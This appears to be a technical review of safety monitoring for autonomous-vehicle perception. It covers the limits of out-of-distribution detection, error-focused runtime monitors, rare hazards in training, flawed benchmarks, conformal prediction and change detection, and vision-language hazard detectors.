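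Confidence scores can be low for familiar images and high for OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several things at once, which lowers a network's confidence in any one label. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to separate such photographs from OOD ones, the AUROC fell to about 0.6. Networks also gave pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, scores as high as those for familiar photographs. Across 14 networks, detectors that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted more than 60 per cent of OOD images on average.

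### Remedies that help only partly

Ensembles, often presented as the principled solution, treat disagreement between networks about a label as a sign that they lack knowledge. But the networks converge on the same answers as familiar data accumulate, and they may also agree on a label for an unfamiliar object such as a sofa. Li and colleagues tested a related method, which represents uncertainty about the last layer of a single network, on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. Detection got worse as the training data grew, until it was about as poor as without the method.

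Outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about a collection of unusual images. In Li and colleagues' test, it improved detection for most sets of new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which looked quite unlike the unusual images used in training. It also cut the network's accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. A car with such a network might therefore be better at detecting unfamiliar objects, such as sofas, but worse at recognising pedestrians in fog.

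Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They name autonomous driving as a field where it is unrealistic to expect representative examples, because each new thing is different.

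Larger networks learn more features and detect more, but the largest that Li and colleagues tested, trained on internet-scale image data, still had an irreducible error of more than 5 per cent on the hardest set. The best existing detector also remained well below the oracle. A more accurate classifier does not necessarily make a better detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 versions of one network and found that, as accuracy rose, average detection first improved and then declined. Some training techniques that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of images, squeeze the features together and make familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

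Li and colleagues found no consistent gain from combining confidence with distance. *CORE* (2026) has since improved on earlier combinations. It splits the features into a part that determines confidence and a remainder that does not affect the logits, then scores the two separately. It had the highest average AUROC in its comparison, 0.849 across five pairings of network and dataset, and came first in three of them. However, the remainder can only contain what the network has learned to extract.

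Generative models do not depend on a classifier's features, but a better model of familiar data can be a worse detector. In Li and colleagues' example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, with its curve centred far below 0, flags the highest values and achieves 0.921. It does better because the OOD values happen to be higher than the familiar ones, which nobody could learn from the familiar data.

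### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not catch every mistake a network makes. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed, in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, judging runtime monitors by whether they reject the network's wrong answers. They call the inputs a network gets right its model scope, and all other inputs out-of-model-scope. Model scope depends on the particular network, so retraining changes it, whereas whether an input is out-of-distribution depends only on the training data.

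A network can recognise a cyclist in snow even if its training images contain no snow, and it can miss a cyclist on a sunny day even if thousands of those images show similar scenes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks only whether an input differs from the training data, so even a perfect one will reject the correct answer in the snow and accept the mistake in the sun.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector in 54 scenarios, which combined 27 OOD datasets with two types of network. The datasets contained new classes, images altered by changes such as blur or brightness, and adversarial inputs. The simulated detector used the known labels to flag every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. In at least half of the 18 scenarios with new classes, it missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors. It detected a smaller share of errors on altered and adversarial images,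 where it also rejected many correct answers.

Figures that they report for one network show how this happens. It classified 93.7 per cent of the original test images correctly and 55.2 per cent after a large increase in brightness. Suppose that a test contains the same number of each:

$$\text{detection rate}=\frac{44.8}{44.8+6.3}\approx 0.88$$

The perfect detector flags all the brightened images, including the 44.8 per cent that the network gets wrong. It flags none of the original images, so it misses the network's errors on 6.3 per cent of them. Unfamiliar images would be much rarer in operation than in this test. If only one image in 1,000 were brightened, the same detector would catch less than 1 per cent of the network's errors, because almost all of them would occur on ordinary images.

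Tests on unfamiliar inputs can also mislead developers who are choosing between monitors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the target was network errors or OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of network errors but not of OOD inputs. It accepts an image only if the image's features fall inside boxes drawn around the features of the training images. Leaving out the training images that the network misclassified, 127 out of 50,000 in one case, stopped them from stretching the boxes and raised the average detection rate from 0.75 to 0.77. Average precision, the share of rejected images that the network had misclassified, stayed at 0.68 after rounding, but a statistical test across the scenarios showed a slight loss. The gain is small, but the change requires no extra computation while the system is running.

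### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested how well different kinds of monitor complement one another. Their network locates the runway in images from an aircraft that is about to land. They trained it on synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 more, which showed 79 other runways. Three monitors checked each image:

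- The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and angle with the range allowed for landing.
- The OOD monitor measured the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected values that were extreme for the training data.
- The out-of-model-scope monitor compared the network's internal values with boxes around those from correct detections in training.

Dario and colleagues group the scores based on confidence and feature distance with the third kind, because those scores depend on the network as well as the image.

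| Monitors | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | All images rejected | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 23% |
| OOD | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 20% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 48% |

The first three columns of figures are percentages of all test images. With all three monitors, the share of images with an undetected error fell by about half, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other. But the results look less favourable in the last two columns, which are derived from their figures. Together, the monitors caught 48 per cent of the errors while rejecting 40.8 per cent of images, and rejecting that many images at random would catch 40.8 per cent of the errors. Separately, the ODD and OOD monitors did little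 better than random rejection. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor did much better, catching 20 per cent of errors while rejecting 10.6 per cent of images. The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, so better ones may well exist. A designer may also want to reject every image outside the ODD, even if the network gets it right.

The results changed when the researchers damaged the images with blur, fog, noise or extra brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of the images. The OOD monitor rejected all of them, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only about one error in 17. The out-of-model-scope monitor probably did so poorly because it checks the boxes that the network draws around runways, so it has nothing to check when the network overlooks the runway and draws no box. Under a medium blur like that of frosted glass,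 however, the OOD monitor caught fewer than one error in six.

### Predicting missed people

When a pedestrian detector misses a person, it likewise returns no box for them, not even one with a low confidence score. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict these misses. They labelled each of about 64,000 photographs as safe if a standard object detector had found everyone in it, and as unsafe otherwise. The monitor converts the object detector's internal features and those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, into two lists of 64 numbers each. The smaller the angle between the two lists, the safer the monitor rates the image.

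On ordinary photographs, the monitor separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.929. Three OOD detectors scored between 0.525 and 0.543 on the same task, barely better than chance. The photographs came from the same source as the training data, and a small or partly hidden person doesn't make a street scene unusual. Without a monitor, the object detector found 64.3 per cent of the people. With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the object detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. With the OOD detectors in the monitor's place, it found at most 65.5 per cent.

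Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because their monitor learned from examples of failure and the OOD detectors did not. A simpler monitor trained on the same labels but using only DINO's features reached 69.1 per cent, so the labels alone do not explain the gain.

The new monitor's advantage shrank on images unlike the training data. Across six sets of such images, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the object detector found only 34.2 per cent of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 32.8 per cent with the best OOD detector and 29.1 per cent with no monitor. In bad weather, the most relevant set for a car, the new monitor raised the figure from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent, so the object detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in accepted images. On sketches, two of the OOD detectors beat the new monitor. Learning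 from past failures thus works well for similar failures but much less well for new kinds.

### Familiar things in new combinations

Some hazards involve only familiar objects. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares two scenes with a stop sign, a pole and a person touching the pole. In the first, a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed pole, so the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on. In the second, a construction worker is holding up the pole, so the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A car that mistakes the worker for a pedestrian may drive into the roadworks.

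Any reasonable training set includes stop signs, poles and people. A detector that scores each object separately is therefore unlikely to flag any of them, even when the way they are connected creates a hazard. Developers cannot collect examples of every such connection, because 100 kinds of ordinary object can form 161,700 different groups of three, without counting the ways each group can be arranged.

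The same difficulty arises with a single object in an unusual setting. *Out of Context* (2026) explains it by separating the probability of an observation in a given context, $p(x\mid c)$, from its overall probability:

$$p(x)=\sum_c p(c)\,p(x\mid c)$$

Suppose 20 per cent of training images come from city centres, where one image in ten shows a person standing in the road, and 80 per cent come from motorways, where one in 100,000 does. Overall, 2 per cent of images show a person in the road, so a detector that ignores context will treat a person on a motorway as ordinary. The detector could flag the person if it took the type of road into account. In Koopman's stop sign example, the deciding context may be out of view, such as roadworks round a corner.

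Network designers also deliberately remove some of this context, because a network that recognises a lorry anywhere in an image is more useful than one that recognises it only in the right-hand lane. But Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) observe in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that only a network that is sensitive to location will register a known object in an unusual place as unfamiliar. The insensitivity to location that helps a network recognise a lorry lying across the road can therefore also prevent it from detecting that the lorry's position is unusual.

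### Rare cases that training neglects

Koopman also distinguishes hazards outside the training distribution from hazards that belong to it but are very rare. A sample of a million lottery tickets will probably not include a grand prize winner, even though the tickets come from the right lottery. Similarly, a driving dataset can represent ordinary roads accurately but contain no dry road with spilled oil. Koopman's team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction sites.

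A few examples may not be enough either. Training usually adjusts a network to reduce its average error over all examples. If a share $\rho$ of them is rare, the adjustment at each step is, on average,

$$g=(1-\rho)\,g_{\text{common}}+\rho\,g_{\text{rare}}$$

where $g_{\text{common}}$ and $g_{\text{rare}}$ are the adjustments that would help most with the common and the rare cases. Suppose that 10 of a million training images show an overturned lorry. A change that makes the network recognise all 10 but causes 20 mistakes on ordinary images increases the average error, so training works against it, even if the 20 mistakes are harmless and any of the 10 would be fatal.

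Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, add that random variation makes rare cases even harder to learn from. Training estimates each adjustment to the network from a small batch of examples. If one image in 100,000 shows an overturned lorry, only about one in 390 batches of 256 images includes one. Liu and Feng consider the extreme case in which the adjustments from common examples average to zero but still add noise. If these adjustments are individually as large as those from rare examples, the variance of the estimate is at least $1/\rho$ times what it would be if training ignored the common examples, where $\rho$ is the proportion of rare examples. For cases that make up one in a million, training would need at least a million times as many examples to estimate the adjustment equally precisely. Equal size is most plausible at the start of training. Later,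 the network handles common examples well, so they produce smaller adjustments and the increase in variance may be much lower.

Developers can show the network rare cases more often or give them more weight, but they have to identify those cases first. Liu and Feng point out that training requires near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as crashes. They add that most research on unbalanced image data deals with ratios of around 100 to 1, while safety-critical driving situations may involve ratios of a million to 1. Schmidt and colleagues no longer count a condition as a corner case once the training data include it. That is reasonable for rain, since one drive in it produces thousands of images, but too optimistic for overturned lorries if the data contain only ten of them.

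An OOD detector offers no protection here. The lorries are in the training data, so the detector is correct to call them familiar.

### How benchmarks choose their unknowns

Detectors nevertheless perform well on standard tests. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found high AUROCs across detectors for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. But the detectors' scores for different kinds of OOD image overlapped heavily, so a high score did not show which kind had been detected. A car that should slow down for fog but stop for an unknown object would need a detector that can distinguish the two.

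The significance of a high AUROC depends on which images researchers chose as unknown. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers treat one dataset as familiar and other datasets as OOD. For CIFAR-10, the "near" sets contain photographs of other everyday classes, and the "far" sets include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. A detector that can recognise handwritten digits as unknown by their plain backgrounds may still miss a new kind of vehicle on a familiar street.

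Detectors score lower when the unknown classes are more similar to the known ones. *ClusterMine* (2025) compared six detectors, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.94 to 0.96 on SUN, a set of scene photographs, but only from 0.80 to 0.86 on SSB, whose classes are close to the known ones. Another popular set, Places, overlaps with the known classes by about 60 per cent, so detectors can score higher on it by rejecting things they should accept. The detector that came first on Places came last on a hand-picked set with almost no overlap.

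Mistakes in a benchmark can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) investigated a test on scanned documents in which one detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The supposedly unknown class, memos, had been in the training data, so the detector correctly rated the memos as more familiar than the new documents of known classes.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious problem with the usual benchmark for systems that must locate objects, such as those in cars. The benchmark runs an object detector on images that supposedly contain no known classes and counts every detection as a mistake. An OOD method scores well by flagging these mistakes. But some of the images did contain known classes, such as people, so some of the "mistakes" were correct detections. The benchmark also ignores objects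 that the detector misses, so an undetected camel does not affect the score.

A detector trained on driving scenes detected nothing in 59 per cent of the images in one of the OOD sets, yet an OOD method could still achieve a perfect AUROC on this set. Montoya and colleagues removed the known classes and also counted overlooked objects. Unknown objects that resembled known ones were easier to locate but more likely to be mistaken for a known class, while very different objects were more likely to be missed.

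Even on a sound benchmark, a high AUROC can overstate how useful a detector would be in a car, where it must raise very few false alarms. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.95. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detector catches half of the unfamiliar images, but at ten images a second it raises a false alarm every ten seconds. If the threshold is tightened to allow one false alarm in 10,000 images, or about one every 17 minutes, the detector catches only 8 per cent of the unfamiliar images.

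## What do statistical guarantees on an online warning promise?

Designers have to choose the detector score at which a car slows down or stops. Two statistical methods set this threshold so that an error rate stays within a chosen limit. Conformal prediction limits the average share of dangerous situations that pass without a warning, provided that those situations are like the ones on record. Sequential change detection limits how often false alarms occur in normal conditions. Neither method guarantees a warning of a hazard unlike any on record.

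### From past failures to a threshold

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, built a system that warns a driver when another vehicle is about to come too close. Software forecasts how nearby vehicles will move, and the system warns if the forecast gap is small enough. Because forecasts can be wrong, the threshold needs a margin. Suppose that the designers are willing to miss 5 per cent of dangerous situations:

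1. They collect a calibration set, here 99 recorded situations in which another vehicle did come too close.
2. They give each situation a score, here the gap that the software had forecast. A large score means that the forecast gave little sign of the danger.
3. They sort the scores and take the 95th smallest, say 6 metres, as the threshold. Such a cut-off in a sorted list is a quantile.
4. On the road, the system warns whenever the forecast gap is 6 metres or less.

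Now a new dangerous situation occurs. It is exchangeable with the recorded ones if all orders of the 100 situations are equally likely, so that nothing marks out the new one. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The system misses it only if the score ranks between 96th and 100th, which has a probability of 5 per cent. In general, with $n$ recorded failures and an accepted miss rate $\varepsilon$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

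$$k=\lceil(1-\varepsilon)(n+1)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up.

This argument uses only the ranks, so the guarantee holds however bad the forecasts are, but it does not limit false alarms. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers for a robot gripper, the share of failed grasps without a warning stayed within the limit, but the system also raised an alarm for 90 to 95 per cent of successful grasps.

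The same steps can turn a single prediction into a range. If 95 of 99 past forecasts of a pedestrian's position were off by at most 0.8 metres, a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around the next forecast will contain the pedestrian about 95 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this percentage the coverage.

### Why rare failures defeat calibration

For a miss rate of 1 per cent, 99 recorded failures are just enough. The threshold is then the largest of the 99 scores, and the system misses a new failure only if its score exceeds them all. With 98 failures, the formula asks for the 99th smallest of 98 scores. There is no such score, so the system has to warn all the time. The number of failures needed is

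$$n\geq\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1$$

which comes to 19 for a miss rate of 5 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent.

Luo and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the false-alarm rate when there are fewer recorded failures than this. If a system with a promised miss rate of $\varepsilon$ bases its warnings only on how a new score ranks among $n$ recorded failures, its false-alarm rate is at least $1-(n+1)\varepsilon$. With 30 failures and a promised miss rate of 1 per cent, it must raise an alarm in at least 69 per cent of harmless situations.

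Designers may also need some of the recorded failures to train the warning system, which leaves fewer for setting its threshold. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system for a small drone, built from 25 recorded failures. The method uses all 25 both to recognise danger and to set the threshold, so the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1 in 26, or 3.8 per cent. If an ordinary classifier trained on 15 of them and kept 10 for calibration, the lowest miss rate it could guarantee would be 1 in 11, or 9.1 per cent.

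A warehouse robot may drop 99 parcels in a few weeks, but recording 99 fatal crashes would take billions of miles of driving. Luo and colleagues instead calibrated their warning on cases where vehicles came too close to each other, which happen much more often. Their guarantee covers these close encounters, and it extends to fatal crashes only if the forecasts before crashes are no worse. Unknown unknowns have no recorded failures on which to calibrate a warning.

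It may seem odd that 99 failures are enough, when the rule of three would ask for about 300. The difference is that the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the designers might have collected. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that any one calibration set gives a somewhat different coverage. With 99 failures and the threshold at the largest score, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds $\theta$ is

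$$(1-\theta)^{99}$$

There is a 37 per cent chance that the miss rate is above 1 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance that it is above 3 per cent. So more than a third of designers who followed the method correctly would have a system that misses more often than the 1 per cent they promised.

A car runs on one calibration set, so its passengers don't benefit from good average coverage over other sets. For this reason, *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses a stricter guarantee, which holds with high probability for the set the designers have. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose a guarantee of this type for small calibration sets, where coverage varies most. The rule of three applies again under the stricter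 guarantee, so ensuring a miss rate of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 recorded failures.

### Average coverage and the situation at hand

The promised miss rate is also an average over all kinds of failure. Suppose one failure in 200 involves a flooded lane. A warning system that misses all of these failures and no others has a miss rate of 0.5 per cent, which is within a limit of 1 per cent.

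Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this effect in an object detector for road scenes. They set its confidence threshold so that the detector would miss at most 20 per cent of objects on average over fog, rain, snow and sand, but it missed 25.1 per cent in fog. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, it missed 28 to 36 per cent at night.

Designers would prefer a guarantee for the car's current situation. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no method can usefully provide one without assumptions about the data. When inputs vary continuously, a method without such assumptions can guarantee 95 per cent coverage for every input only by giving ranges of infinite average length.

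Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a weaker guarantee would be possible, one that covers every group making up at least a share $\delta$ of all cases. There is a crude way to get it, which is to promise an overall miss rate of $\varepsilon\delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Even if all the misses fall into one group of size $\delta$, the miss rate in that group is at most

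$$\frac{\varepsilon\delta}{\delta}=\varepsilon$$

Barber and colleagues proved that no method valid for every distribution can give substantially narrower ranges. The calibration data can never rule out that the predictions fail for some small group, because that group may fall between the data points.

Lowering the overall miss rate to 1 in 10,000 is a crude way to ensure that a warning system misses at most 1 per cent of failures in every group that makes up at least 1 per cent of all failures. It requires 9,999 recorded failures, instead of the 99 needed for an overall miss rate of 1 per cent, and that many are hard to collect when failures are rare.

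Designers can obtain a guarantee for groups they choose in advance, such as fog and snow, by calibrating for each group separately. Each group then needs its own 99 failures for a miss rate of 1 per cent. Calibrating this way brought Taylor and colleagues' detector back within the limit of 20 per cent in every kind of weather and at night. It produced 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image in the four kinds of bad weather, but 43 to 117 at night, which would be hard for any planner to use. The car also has to identify which group it is in, and their camera-based weather estimators failed to single out fog.

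### When new cases differ from the recorded ones

The guarantees described so far assume exchangeability. Changes in weather, lighting or sensors after calibration can break this assumption, as *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) warns.

In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) used simulated drives to test a monitor that receives a camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it and is meant to flag paths that lead to a collision. They calibrated it to catch 90 per cent of these paths, then tested it on scenarios left out of the calibration. With the usual calibration method, which treats safe and unsafe paths separately, the monitor caught 77.5 per cent of the unsafe paths with one underlying model and 80.5 per cent with another.

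Marques and colleagues then gave more weight to calibration cases that resembled the current image. This raised the figures to 89.6 and 88.4 per cent, but it also raised the share of safe paths that the monitor flagged, from about 30 per cent to 51.8 and 44.5 per cent. They acknowledge that exchangeability fails in their data, because frames from the same drive resemble one another and the test scenarios are new. The result close to 90 per cent is encouraging, but it comes from three families of scenarios, and no theorem guarantees it for a fourth.

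### Adding up small signs of change

Conformal prediction treats each situation separately. Some dangers show up only as a slight, lasting change, such as when snow makes other drivers behave a little differently than a car's software expects. Sequential change detection adds up evidence of such changes over time.

The best-known procedure is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Let $e_t$ be the error of the car's forecasts at time step $t$, with the probability density $f$ in normal conditions and $g$ after the change. The procedure keeps a running total:

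$$W_t=\max\left(0,\;W_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right)$$

The total increases with each error that is more probable after the change than before it. Any other error reduces the total, but never below zero. The system raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

In an invented example, errors average 3 metres in normal conditions and 4 metres in snow, with a standard deviation of 1 metre in both. The logarithm then equals the error minus 3.5.

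| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in metres | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Change in the total | −0.3 | −0.9 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

With a threshold of 2.5, the alarm comes at the sixth step, although none of the six errors would be remarkable on its own.

A lower threshold gives an earlier alarm but more false ones. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this with simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th sample. CUSUM detected the change 60 samples after it occurred with a threshold of 2, but would have raised a false alarm at the 112th sample with a threshold of 1.

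The guarantee concerns the average run length to a false alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines this as the expected number of observations before an alarm if no change ever occurs. Designers choose a minimum run length $A$ and set the threshold accordingly. For large $A$, the average delay in detecting a change is then about

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln A}{D}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence of the change each observation adds on average. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are $s$ standard deviations apart, $D=s^2/2$.

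Suppose the designers allow one false alarm in 10,000 steps and the car takes ten steps a second. CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 18 steps, or two seconds. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation takes 100 times as long, about three minutes. If the change doesn't affect the errors, $D$ is zero and the formula gives no finite delay. A washed-out culvert under a road that looks intact does not make other cars harder to predict, so this procedure would raise an alarm there only by chance.

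For a given limit on false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any procedure when the designers know both $f$ and $g$. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no procedure is fastest for every possible moment of change, so Lorden proposed in 1971 to minimise the delay in the worst case. Designers can measure $f$ from ordinary driving, but not $g$ for a hazard that nobody has recorded.

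### Detecting changes in unpredictable traffic

A car's forecast errors vary even when nothing is wrong. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) found that errors in three real traffic datasets fell into two modes, one low and one high. The high-error mode accounted for 6 to 42 per cent of cases, depending on the data and the forecasting model. A single warning threshold is therefore either too sensitive on busy streets or too slow on empty ones.

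Guo and Su's version of CUSUM estimates at each step which mode the car is in, then uses a running total and a threshold specific to that mode. When the modes switched as they might in real traffic, this reduced the average delay by 30 to 40 per cent compared with a single-mode CUSUM, for example from 18.7 to 11.2 steps. To produce changes with a known starting point, they altered recorded trajectories to make the forecasts worse.

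They also varied how much the detector's designers know about the change:

| Knowledge of errors after the change | Average delay in steps | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 8.2 | 0.034 | 0.95 |
| Average and variance only | 9.1 | 0.036 | 0.93 |
| Unknown | 12.4 | 0.035 | 0.895 |

The delay was 50% longer when the change was unknown, while the false-alarm rate barely changed because it depends on normal conditions. But even in the last row, the designers assume that errors will grow by at least a set amount. The false-alarm rate is also high. By the study's definition, it is the inverse of the average run length, so a rate of 0.035 means a false alarm about every 29 steps.

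A driver who brakes after 12.4 steps instead of 8.2 might still be in time, depending on how long a step lasts. The alarm is further delayed because the car can score a three-second forecast only after the three seconds have passed. Any such alarm would come too late for a child who runs into the road. The method suits lasting conditions, such as snow or a failing sensor.

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) does not require specifying $g$. It models normal errors with a hidden Markov model that switches between the low and high modes. The detector compares pairs of consecutive errors with the pairs found in normal data, so it can also respond when the modes switch more often but the errors keep their usual sizes. The guaranteed time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the limit on the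 delay grows only in proportion to it. The delay limit applies only if the change moves the distribution of these pairs by more than an offset the designers set beforehand.

With the threshold set to detect 95 per cent of altered cases, the new detector's false-alarm rate was 24 per cent on motorways, 31 per cent in mixed city traffic and 39 per cent in dense city traffic, compared with 36, 43 and 51 per cent for the 2025 method. The new detector's average delay for unknown changes was 16.7 steps, about the same as the 16.4 steps of a CUSUM that assumed a minimum shift of suitable size. The test changes moved vehicles by only half a metre on average but more than doubled the forecast errors, so they were the kind of change that a monitor of forecast errors detects best.

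### How many alarms are real?

Even a warning system with excellent error rates can produce almost nothing but false alarms if hazards are rare. Suppose that a car meets one hazard per million miles, that the system detects 99 per cent of hazards, and that it raises one false alarm per 1,000 harmless miles. In a million miles, it raises 0.99 real alarms on average and 1,000 false ones:

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99+1{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

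Detecting every hazard would raise the detection rate only from 0.99 to 1, so nearly all the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms. The last column of the table applies the same rates to a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, and encounters four hazards a week.

| One false alarm per | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms per week in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
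| 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 400 |
| 100,000 miles | 1 in 11 | 40 |
| 1 million miles | 1 in 2 | 4 |

For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms have to be as rare as detected hazards, about one per million miles, which is a thousandfold reduction. A higher threshold can achieve this, but the system then misses more hazards. If the scores of harmless and hazardous miles follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold that far cuts the detection rate from 99 to about 73 per cent.

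Whether one real alarm in 1,000 is acceptable depends on what the car does in response. Taylor and colleagues propose a rule for object detections that applies equally well here. Let $\lambda$ be the number of false alarms that the designers would accept to avoid one miss, and $p$ the probability that an alarm is real. Ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of $\lambda p$, and responding to it has an expected cost of $1-p$. Responding is therefore worthwhile if

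$$p\geq\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

If an alarm only makes the vehicle slow down briefly, designers might well accept 1,000 false alarms to avoid one miss, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the alarm is real would just about justify slowing down. An emergency stop on a motorway can itself cause a crash, so $\lambda$ would have to be much smaller and the alarm much more likely to be real.

### What the methods deliver when their assumptions hold

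When new failures do resemble recorded ones, conformal prediction works with little data. Luo and colleagues calibrated their driver warning on 50 to 70 dangerous situations and tested it on real traffic from Boston and Singapore. The miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting, and the false-alarm rate was well below 1 per cent. For the robot gripper with its original score, a 5 per cent limit on the miss rate gave a miss rate of 5 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 11 per cent. Raising the limit to 10 per cent reduced the false-alarm rate to 4 per cent.

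The designers do not need to know how good the forecasting software is, or how common danger is on the road. The threshold depends only on dangerous situations, so they can deliberately collect these without weakening the guarantee, as long as the ones they find are typical. If conditions change, about 50 new examples are enough to recalibrate the threshold for a miss rate of a few per cent. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), a test pilot watches a number calculated by the same reasoning and breaks off the manoeuvre when it exceeds the accepted miss rate.

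The guarantee is more useful to a single driver than to the operator of a fleet. Most drivers will face at most one collision, and the guarantee limits the chance that the warning fails then. But it does not rule out the warning failing in many cars that meet the same hazard on the same foggy morning. Luo and colleagues found no sign of such clusters of failures when they repeated their test 100 times, but they shuffled the scenes at random each time, which would have broken up any cluster tied to one place or day.

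Operators can check a change detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary driving. Change detection also takes little computing time. Guo and Su's 2025 detector took 5.1 milliseconds per step, compared with 38.7 for an ensemble of networks, so a car can run it continuously alongside its other monitors.

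## Do vision-language models recognise hazards that smaller detectors miss?

Vision-language models learn from images and text from the web, so they can often name a hazard that no driving dataset contains. In tests, they catch some hazards that smaller detectors miss, especially ordinary objects in misleading combinations. But they also label many unusual but harmless things as dangerous, and they often leave out hazards they weren't asked about. When such a model drives the car, it may plan a path through a pedestrian it has just described in text.

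### What web-scale training adds

CLIP, an early vision-language model, turns images and phrases into lists of numbers that are similar when the phrase fits the image. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, used it to score road scenes without training it on hazards:

$$\Lambda(x)=\max_{h}\,\langle f(x),g(h)\rangle-\max_{n}\,\langle f(x),g(n)\rangle$$

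Here $f(x)$ is the list for the image, $g(h)$ is the list for a hazardous phrase such as "road debris on the street", and $g(n)$ is the list for a harmless phrase such as "a clear lane ahead". The angle brackets denote similarity, and a positive score indicates a hazard. A sofa on the road could match "road debris" even if no driving dataset has a class for sofas.

However, the six hazardous phrases are still a fixed list, and a flooded lane fits none of them well. Adding motion blur to 2,000 road images also reversed 24 per cent of the verdicts, mostly from hazardous to safe.

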